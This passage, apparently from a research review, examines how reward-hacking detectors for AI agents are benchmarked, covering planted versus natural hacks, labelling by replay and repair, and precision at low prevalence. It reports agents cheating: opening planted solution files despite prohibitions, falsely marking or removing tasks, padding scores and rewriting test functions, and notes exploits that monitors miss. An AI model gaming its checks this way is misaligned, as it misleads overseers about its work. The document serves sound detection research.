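GPT-5.4 gave these runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for runs without the instruction. The test set's 467 clean cases consist of 248 runs with the instruction and 219 without it. With any threshold up to 0.94, GPT-5.4 would flag at least 124 of the 467, a false-positive rate of about 27% or more. Belenky and colleagues left out the 248 runs when they compared GPT-5.4 with their own detector. Without those runs, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.951 and their detector had 0.965. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall was 71% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for their detector.

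Adding the 248 runs back lowers their detector's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.947 and its recall from 91% to 83%. Since AUROC is an average over clean cases, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.93 for distinguishing hacks from the added runs alone, so the detector responds to more than the instruction. Unlike GPT-5.4, it had the advantage of being trained on such runs as clean examples.

Belenky and colleagues argue that including these runs would penalise GPT-5.4 for correctly flagging adversarial material in the agents' reasoning. This is reasonable if the detector is meant to find suspicious text. But a detector meant to find hacks should classify an agent as clean if it discusses cheating and then solves the task properly, and a benchmark that leaves out such agents overstates how well the detector does this.

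However, this argument relies on labels that may be wrong. About half of these runs in the full dataset, 1,212 of 2,376, earned no reward. Belenky and colleagues call them refusals that failed, but an agent would also earn no reward if it tried to cheat and the test program caught it. Quan and colleagues treat such runs as ambiguous and exclude them from the yes-or-no labels. Jiang and colleagues prefer to count attempts whether or not they succeed, and under that rule some of these runs would be hacks. Part of the apparent fall in AUROC may therefore come from real attempts labelled as clean.

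### Planting a hack in an honest transcript

Unprompted hacks are rare. With a neutral prompt, Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that agents doing machine-learning research seldom hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and that the hacks that did occur were of only a few types.

The HackBench benchmark combines 41 transcripts that contain natural hacks with 128 that contain planted ones. To plant a hack, a language model (GLM-5.2) inserts commands, such as ones that add the test data to the training data, into a transcript of honest work. It then edits later outputs to match the inserted commands. Two other models check the result, and people decide the cases where those two disagree.

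The main argument for planting hacks is that researchers know exactly which commands make up each hack. Somebody has to find natural hacks first, and any that everyone overlooks end up labelled as clean. Recall measured on these labels is too high because it leaves out the missed hacks. In the natural part of HackBench, GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts before people reviewed its candidates, so hacks that this model can't recognise are probably missing. Planting also lets researchers choose the hack's type and position.

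The task is to name the hacking commands, which is harder than deciding whether a transcript contains a hack. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is part of a hack. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. GLM-5.2, which wrote the planted hacks, scored lowest of the eight models, at 32.33.

If a transcript has one hacking command and the detector names it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%, though a human reviewer would probably be satisfied with that answer. Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark measures how well a detector identifies the hacking commands but not how often it would flag a transcript with no hack.

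Planted hacks make up three quarters of the benchmark, so they count for most of the average. If Claude Opus 5's average F1 were 60 on planted hacks, it would have to be 80 on natural ones to produce the overall score. If it were 70 on planted hacks, it would have to be 49 on natural ones. Natural hacks could therefore be much easier or much harder to locate than planted ones with the same overall score.

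### Planting an opportunity

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder named "admin", which contains the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. The folder is a temptation, and the agent decides for itself whether to access the files. Monitoring software records any access, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it to 59.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt explicitly prohibited reading the folder, Gemini 3.1 Pro still read it in 16.3% of tasks.

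Roth and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that cheats in some other way counts as clean, so the rates are lower bounds. Someone testing a detector on these transcripts could trust the positive labels more than the negative ones, and some apparent false positives might be real hacks.

The record of file accesses also establishes with certainty only that the agent accessed the files. Whether that was cheating depends on what the agent had reason to believe. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note they reproduce just describes the contents. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, found a full reference solution in them, and told the user so in its final report, offering to redo the work without the file. This run looks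 the same in the record as one in which an agent secretly copies the solution.

These transcripts have another drawback as test material for detectors. All the recorded hacks involve the same folder, so a search for its name would probably find nearly all of them. Because the opportunity to hack is so uniform, deciding whether an agent hacked is easy, but the hacks are a poor sample of what a detector will meet elsewhere.

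Even the ranking of models by how often they cheat depends on the kind of opportunity they have. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated in 78% to 100% of cases on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, but in at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four when it could read the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A detector tested on only one of these benchmarks would be scored on one kind of hack, and the mix of models producing the hacks would depend on the benchmark.

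### Do planted hacks stand for natural ones?

Inserted, instructed and spontaneous hacks are likely to differ. When a hack is inserted into a transcript, the agent never planned it and never refers back to it. An agent told to cheat may look for a weakness at once, while an agent with honest intentions may cheat only after other approaches fail. In Terminal Wrench, the first fifth of a transcript accounts for about 54% of the influence on Belenky and colleagues' detector, usually because the agent inspects the test program before exploiting it. This doesn't prove that the instruction to cheat causes early cheating. Agents that Roth and colleagues had only warned about a possible vulnerability also tended to open the planted files early, half of them within the first quarter of the run, although the files were in a conspicuous folder that was easy to find early.

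Staged situations can also look different from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied automated audits in which one model simulates a user and tools to see how another behaves. They measured realism with a win rate against transcripts of real use. In audits of reward hacking, giving the auditing model system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, which means the transcripts became harder to tell from real ones. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, but a detector trained on the less realistic transcripts could still learn cues that real ones lack.

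Tests of detectors described earlier provide evidence that artificial hacks can be good enough for training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a detector on synthetic transcripts, and it flagged every hack that a later model produced on its own. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on attempts whose prompts permitted shortcuts. The unchanged detectors had AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00 on attempts whose prompts lacked that permission.

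Both results come from favourable conditions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew the weaknesses of the test program in advance, so their synthetic transcripts depicted the same exploits that the later model used. Jiang and colleagues kept the same model and the same kind of programming problem. There is no reason to expect equally good transfer to an exploit that nobody anticipated, and their detectors did much worse on test tampering when it was missing from the training data.

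Planted hacks are therefore most useful for training, and for measuring how recall varies with the type, length or position of a hack. A benchmark also needs natural hacks, even if only a few dozen, to check that the results carry over, and it should report separate scores for the two kinds. With 41 natural hacks, a measured recall of 70% has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 82%. That is wide, but narrow enough to identify a detector that works only on planted examples.

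### Comparing transcripts side by side

The number of examples a detector sees at once also affects its score. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, one of the two tool-use sources on which Quan and colleagues' detectors did poorly. TRACE contains 268 simulated coding sessions with hacks of 54 types and 249 without hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the entire sessions, including the user's messages and the tool outputs. It was told to make the hacks subtle and have them emerge gradually.

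Deshpande and colleagues gave language models either a single session or a group of five or ten to compare. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. This rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for clean sessions, although the name suggests the share of hacks found. TRACE has nearly equal numbers of hacks and clean sessions, so tossing a coin would score about 50%.

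A model can score below a coin flip by flagging too little. One that flags nothing has an F1 of 65% for clean sessions and 0% for hacks, which averages 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this pattern on single sessions, where all its flags were correct but it missed most hacks. Its score rose 34 points when sessions were judged in groups of ten. Part of the weakness on single sessions may therefore come from too high a threshold for flagging, which could be lowered, rather than from an inability to tell hacks from honest work.

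The wording of the prompt could also contribute to the gain. Deshpande and colleagues print a prompt with instructions to compare sessions and identify outliers, which implies that some exist and makes little sense for a single session. If they used this prompt in both conditions, the single-session scores are probably too low. A prompt written for single sessions would give a better baseline.

Still, comparing sessions could plausibly improve a detector. Performance at naming the type of hack rose by about 35% when the group grew from one session to five, with little further gain at ten. It also improved as the share of clean sessions rose from 25% to 90%, perhaps because clean sessions show what normal work looks like. The sessions in TRACE come from different invented projects, but in reinforcement learning a developer often has several attempts at the same task, and comparing those might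 make a shortcut easier to spot.

Scores also depended strongly on the type of hack. Models scored about 0.6 to 0.95 at identifying changes to tests, but only 0 to 0.4 at identifying hacks such as padding code with comments or exploiting leaked information. The same detectors would score much higher on a benchmark with more test changes. Models also tended to judge a session free of hacks because its simulated user had accepted the work, so the share of careless users also affects a benchmark's difficulty.

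People don't always agree on these cases either. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions, and Deshpande and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Their text gives a kappa of 0.82. According to their table, that value applies to the type of hack, while the kappa for whether a session contains a hack at all is 0.776. If half the sessions are hacks and $p_e$ is 0.5, a kappa of 0.776 means that reviewers agree on about 89% of sessions and disagree on 11%.

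The benchmark includes only the generated sessions that reviewers accepted, about 81% of the total. They rejected more sessions with subjective types of hack, such as deliberately inefficient code. This filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many of the borderline cases that a detector in use would still have to classify.

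## False alarms: honest failures and rare hacks

An agent that makes honest mistakes can still score higher than its work deserves. A detector that reacts to the gap between score and real progress will flag such a run as a hack. Honest failures are usually far more common than hacks, so they can easily account for most of the flags. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test around these honest failures.

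### Labels from replay and repair

In this test, an agent checks a list of orders against delivery records, enters what arrived for each order and submits a report. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list, or by marking an order complete before making an entry that cites its delivery records. Real progress is the share of required orders with a correct entry.

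To label a run, a program replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the simulator and looks for either kind of cheating. It then repairs the final state by restoring removed orders or clearing unsupported completion marks, and recalculates the score. If the score drops, the cheating had raised the original score. Kezendirane illustrates this with three scripted runs on the same six orders.

| What the agent did | Score | Real progress | Score after repair |
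|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, with errors in three, and marked all complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recorded three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded three orders and removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three runs have the same score and the same gap, so it takes the repair to tell the honest failure from the hacks. Kezendirane points out that SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, counts its whole gap between visible and hidden test results as hacking, although deliberate exploits explain little of it.

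The labels describe behaviour, so an agent removing an order out of confusion counts as a hack. Cheating that fails to raise the score also counts, because a detector should flag the attempt.

### Two prompts, a stronger model and a rule

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced 60 runs without any encouragement to cheat. Of these, 14 were hacks, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the other two, which contained only a different kind of cheating. In 29 of the 35 honest failures, the score was higher than real progress.

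The detectors were language models that read the agent's actions and a list of the changes those actions made. The checklist prompt defined manipulation as only the two known kinds of cheating. The effect prompt defined it as any action that raises the visible score without real progress, and gave the two kinds as examples. The reference was a simple rule that checks for the two kinds. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates the hacks from the 29 failures that had inflated scores.

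| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, checklist prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, effect prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checklist prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
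| Rule | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

For Llama 8B, changing the prompt worked much like moving a threshold. It reduced missed hacks but increased false alarms, and neither prompt separated the two groups well. Gemini kept false alarms low with both prompts. It is also much better at the task, completing 9 of 10 practice runs correctly while Llama 8B completed 2, but the models differ in too many other ways to prove that task skill explains the difference.

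Fourteen hacks are too few to compare the detectors precisely. The 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC with the effect prompt runs from 0.66 to 0.93, and Llama 8B's runs from 0.53 to 0.77. Comparing their results on the same runs is somewhat more informative. With the effect prompt, Gemini flagged all four hacks that Llama 8B flagged and five more. If the two were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same detector about 6% of the time.

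Extra evidence didn't reliably help. With the checklist prompt, Llama 8B flagged 10 hacks and 10 honest failures without the list of changes, and 13 hacks and 20 honest failures with it. Gemini flagged fewer hacks with the list than without it.

The rule was almost guaranteed a near-perfect result, because it checks for the same two conditions that define the labels. The result still shows that a language model adds little where developers already know the exploit and can write a check for it. The reason to use a language model is to catch exploits that nobody has listed.

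### An exploit that no prompt mentioned

Kezendirane tested this with padding. Suppose an agent has completed two of its four required orders, for a score of 50%. It then adds two orders from outside the task to its list and completes them. The score rises to 4/6, or 67%, but real progress is still 50%. Neither the rule nor any prompt mentions this trick.

Gemini flagged none of the first five padded runs and none of 25 new ones, whichever prompt and evidence it received. The checklist prompt told it to ignore everything except the two known kinds of cheating, so its misses under that prompt are unsurprising, but the effect prompt's definition does cover padding. In the larger test, 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations mentioned the work on orders outside the task, so it usually detected the extra orders but didn't identify completing them as inflating the score.

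Llama 8B, given the full record of actions, flagged all 25 padded runs and none of the 25 honest failures that left as many orders unfinished. But every explanation falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders. The model apparently reacted to a change in the order list and misread an addition as a removal. A harder test would include honest agents that change the list for a good reason. When Llama 8B also received the list of changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs too.

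All 25 padded runs came from one script, so they are closer to one example repeated 25 times than to 25 different exploits. They show that Gemini reliably misses this version of padding, but they are weak evidence of how often it would miss other unfamiliar exploits.

### Four hacks among 288 submissions

A later study in the same paper used a different agent, Llama 3.2 3B, and clearer task instructions. Of 288 submitted runs, 162 were honest failures, 113 were honest successes and only 4 were attempts at the two known exploits. The remaining 9 contained padding, and Kezendirane left them out of the main analysis.

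Llama 8B with the checklist prompt flagged 77 of the honest failures and 39 of the honest successes, 116 false alarms in all. Even if it flagged all four hacks, its precision could be no higher than 4/120, or about 3%. (Counting the padded runs as hacks, and assuming that it flagged every one, would raise the limit to 10%.)

In the first study, the same detector with the same prompt had a precision of 35%, with 13 hacks among 37 flags. Its false-positive rate was 55% of honest runs, higher than the 42% in the later study. Precision was lower in the later study because hacks had fallen from 24% of the runs analysed to 1.4%.

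Llama 8B seems to have flagged ordinary work almost indiscriminately, since it flagged 48% of failures and 35% of successes. The score gap doesn't explain the false alarms on honest failures. In 160 of those 162 failures, the score was below real progress because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete.

### Precision from recall, false-positive rate and prevalence

Take $N$ cases with prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. There are $\pi N$ hacks, of which the detector flags $r\pi N$, and $(1-\pi)N$ clean cases, of which it flags $f(1-\pi)N$. Dividing the flagged hacks by all flagged cases gives the precision, and $N$ cancels:

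$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies to 10,000 cases the 83% recall and 5% false-positive rate that Belenky and colleagues report for their small detector.

| Prevalence | Hacks flagged | Clean cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,150 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 830 | 450 | 65% |
| 1% | 83 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

In the test set that produced these rates, 32% of the transcripts were hacks, so precision was about 89%. It would be much lower in ordinary use, where hacks are rarer. A prevalence of 1% is realistic, since it is close to what Jiang and colleagues found with a neutral prompt. Because precision depends on prevalence, the 90% precision claimed for IR³ means little unless the prevalence is also given.

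The same relation is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a hack by 0.83/0.05, or 16.6. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 6.

When hacks are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision much more than finding the remaining hacks does. At 1% prevalence, perfect recall would raise precision only from 14% to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 46%.

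### How precision changes during training

Prevalence can change greatly within a single training run. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, Qwen3-4B could replace the function that tested its code with one of its own. It hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses before training, and hacked in 79% after 200 training steps with no countermeasures. If a detector's recall stayed at 83% and its false-positive rate at 5%, its precision would rise from about 1.5% to 98% over the run.

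Each training step used 256 responses. At the start, the detector would flag about 13 of them, nearly all clean. By the time hacking reached 10% of responses, it would flag about 33, of which 21 would be hacks. The number of clean responses flagged varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a jump from 13 to 33 is far too large to be chance. A developer can therefore notice an outbreak of hacking from the number of flags, even though about a third of them are still wrong.

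Rearranging the arithmetic gives an estimate of prevalence from the share of cases flagged:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{r - f}.$$

This estimate works well at 10% prevalence but poorly near zero. If the real false-positive rate were 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimated prevalence would be 1.3% even with no hacking.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as the model changes. When a detector is used as a training signal, the model is optimised against it, so the detector's earlier accuracy may not hold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that accuracy before training poorly predicted success during it.

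### High precision when nearly everything is a hack

When hacking is common, even a poor detector can have high precision. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used language models to rewrite a system prompt repeatedly so that another model would earn more reward. They tested detection on these prompts rather than single responses. A judge model flagged prompts that described the hacking strategy, and a flag counted as correct if the prompt led to hacking in at least 40% of the cases where hacking was possible.

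| Task | Prompts flagged | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with hints to a wrong answer | 603 of 632 | 0.85 | 0.54 (30 of 56) |
| Agreeing with users' delusions | 36 of 86 | 0.78 | 0.04 (2 of 47) |
| Word puzzles with self-criticism | 31 of 99 | 0.87 | 0.05 (2 of 39) |

Precision is similar in all three tasks, but on the multiple-choice questions the judge flagged 54% of the prompts that caused little or no hacking. The published numbers imply that about 81% of the prompts for this task met the 40% criterion, so flagging every prompt would have given a precision of about 0.81, close to the judge's 0.85. If only 1% of prompts caused hacking, the same false-positive rate would allow a precision of at most about 0.02.

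The false-positive rate and precision use slightly different sets of clean prompts. For the false-positive rate, Biddulph and Carroll counted only prompts with a hacking rate of 20% or less, but a flagged prompt with a rate of 30% still lowers precision. With a 20% criterion for both, precision on the multiple-choice task is 0.95, but flagging every prompt would give about 0.91.

Most of the 30 false positives were prompts that contained an instruction to hack, which the other model didn't follow reliably. The judge was right to flag these prompts if its purpose is to find bad instructions, but wrong if its purpose is to predict behaviour.

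### Scores that leave prevalence out

Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting a score built only from rates that don't depend on prevalence. A common choice is recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of clean cases that the detector leaves unflagged, or $1-f$. This product is also called g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and flagging at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25.

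A detector with a recall of 83% and a specificity of 95% scores 0.79 at any prevalence, so the score is suitable for comparing detectors across test sets with different shares of hacks. But a developer can't use it to work out how many flags will be false. Swapping the two rates also leaves the score unchanged, even though it changes the precision. At 1% prevalence, precision is 14% for this detector but 5% for one with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 83%.

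A low g-mean² can result from either missed hacks or false alarms. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained language models on rewards that contradicted the task, such as a reward for exceeding a word limit. Another language model then tried to detect the hacking from the trained models' written reasoning. Its average scores on two versions of g-mean² were 0.13 and 0.17, mainly because it flagged only 18% of the hacks. A detector that flagged every hack but also 85% of clean cases would have a similar score, 0.15, because of false alarms.

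The two versions differ in what counts as a clean case. The reward-intent version asks whether the detector can tell a model trained on the flawed reward from a control model trained on the true one. The intervention version asks whether it can tell which responses are hacks:

$$\text{intervention g-mean}^2 = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{r}{q}\Big)\times\sqrt{s_{\text{flawed}}\; s_{\text{control}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the specificity for each model and $q$ is the share of hacks that the flawed reward caused. On a coding task, NVIDIA's Nemotron hacked in 59% of responses after training on the flawed reward and in 15% after training on the true reward. So $q$ is (0.59 − 0.15)/0.59, or 75%, and a detector that flags 75% of the hacks gets the maximum recall score.

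Yan and Hewitt then trained the models to state in their reasoning what the reward favoured. On the coding task, Nemotron's reward-intent score rose to 0.97, but its intervention score was only 0.15. The flawed reward favoured code that passed some tests and failed others. If a model said it would write faulty code and the code then failed every test, the response counted as clean. Flagging that response was therefore a false alarm under the intervention score but correct under the reward-intent score.

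These scores can also depend on very few cases. On the word-limit task, Nemotron's hack rate rounded to 100%, and its scores in the original experiment were 0.31 for reward intent and 0.08 for intervention. Because the hacking model gave almost no clean responses, the difference must come from the specificity for those few or from the value assigned when there are none. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets a missing specificity to 1, so the other model's specificity determines the result. If Nemotron gave no clean responses, that convention would have produced a score of at least 0.31.

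Reporting recall and specificity separately avoids most of this confusion. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's own values influence its answers, reports both alongside g-mean². Specificity was at or near 1 for every model, so the differences in g-mean² between models came mostly from recall.

### How many clean cases a test needs

With rare hacks, precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate, and small tests measure low rates badly. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent clean cases is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit:

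$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 35 clean cases, the 95% limit is 8.2%. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/35, or 8.6%. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for trials with more than 30 patients and no observed side effects. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% limit of 12.3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula for small medical trials that also allows different confidence levels.

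Llama 8B with the effect prompt flagged none of 35 honest failures, but its true false-positive rate could still have been 8%. Although its observed precision was 100%, a false-positive rate of 8% and its recall of 4 in 14 would give a precision of about 3% when 1% of cases are hacks. Gemini flagged one of the 35, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 15% for its false-positive rate. With its recall of 9 in 14, its precision at the same prevalence could be anywhere from 4% to 56%. Uncertainty about recall would widen that range.

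Validating a detector for rare hacks therefore requires many clean test cases. At 0.1% prevalence and 83% recall, at least half of the flags are correct only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.083%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 clean cases with no false alarms, however many hacks the test set contains.

The limit also applies only to clean cases like those in the test. In the later study, Llama 8B with the effect prompt flagged 48 of 162 honest failures, or 30%, far above the first study's 8% limit. Both the agent and the instructions had changed between the studies. No formula based on the original 35 cases could have predicted the higher rate, so developers should collect clean cases from the agents and tasks they intend to monitor.

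Another common problem is that repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Ten attempts may all contain the same innocent action that triggers a false alarm, in which case they provide little more information than one. Testing many different tasks is therefore better than repeating a few.

### Thresholds, costs and human review

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed hack costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, the expected cost per case is

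$$\pi\,(1-r)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,f\,C_{\text{false}}.$$

Lowering the threshold increases both $r$ and $f$, and is worthwhile as long as the total falls. The same calculation can compare detectors. In Kezendirane's first study, Llama 8B with the checklist prompt caught 4 more of the 14 hacks than Gemini with the effect prompt, but flagged 23 more of the 44 honest runs. With that mix of hacks and honest runs, Llama 8B is the better choice if a missed hack is more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of runs were hacks, a missed hack would have to be more than about 180 times as bad.

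If a flag only removes one response from the training data, a false alarm does little harm and a low threshold makes sense. If a flag halts a training run, the threshold should be much higher. Some detectors have only a few usable thresholds. Wong and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-positive rate with most of their detectors, but their judge model gave only whole-number scores, so they could not set its rate precisely.

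Combining detectors involves the same trade-off. Gemini and the rule together caught all 14 known hacks and still flagged only one honest failure. When Belenky and colleagues combined their detector with a version that reads only commands and their results, they caught 7 more of 167 hacks but added 43 false alarms among 333 clean transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contained hacks, that combination would add roughly 300 false alarms for each extra hack it caught.

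Reviewers can check the flags before anyone acts on them. In the example with 10,000 transcripts and 1% prevalence, they would read 578 flagged transcripts to find 83 hacks. At five minutes each, that takes about 48 hours. If the reviewers confirm 95% of the real hacks and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false alarms, precision rises from 14% to 76%. At 0.1% prevalence, it rises from 1.6% to only 24%.

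These numbers are probably optimistic, because an honest failure that misleads a detector may also mislead a person. Two people labelled 120 items for Biddulph and Carroll using the same written criteria and disagreed on 7% of them. A detector's explanation can also mislead reviewers. Llama 8B correctly flagged the padded runs, but its explanation, that the agent had removed orders, was false. A reviewer who checked only that explanation might dismiss a real hack.

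Reviewing a random sample of flags measures precision directly, without an estimate of prevalence, but it doesn't measure how many hacks the detector missed. To estimate that, reviewers must also read transcripts that the detector didn't flag. In the example, 17 of the 9,422 unflagged transcripts contain hacks, so a random sample of 500 has a 40% chance of containing none. Choosing unflagged transcripts with fairly high scores finds some missed hacks sooner, but not those with low scores. In the first padding test, Gemini gave every padded run a score of 0.10 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so reviewers who started with the highest scores would have reached those runs last.
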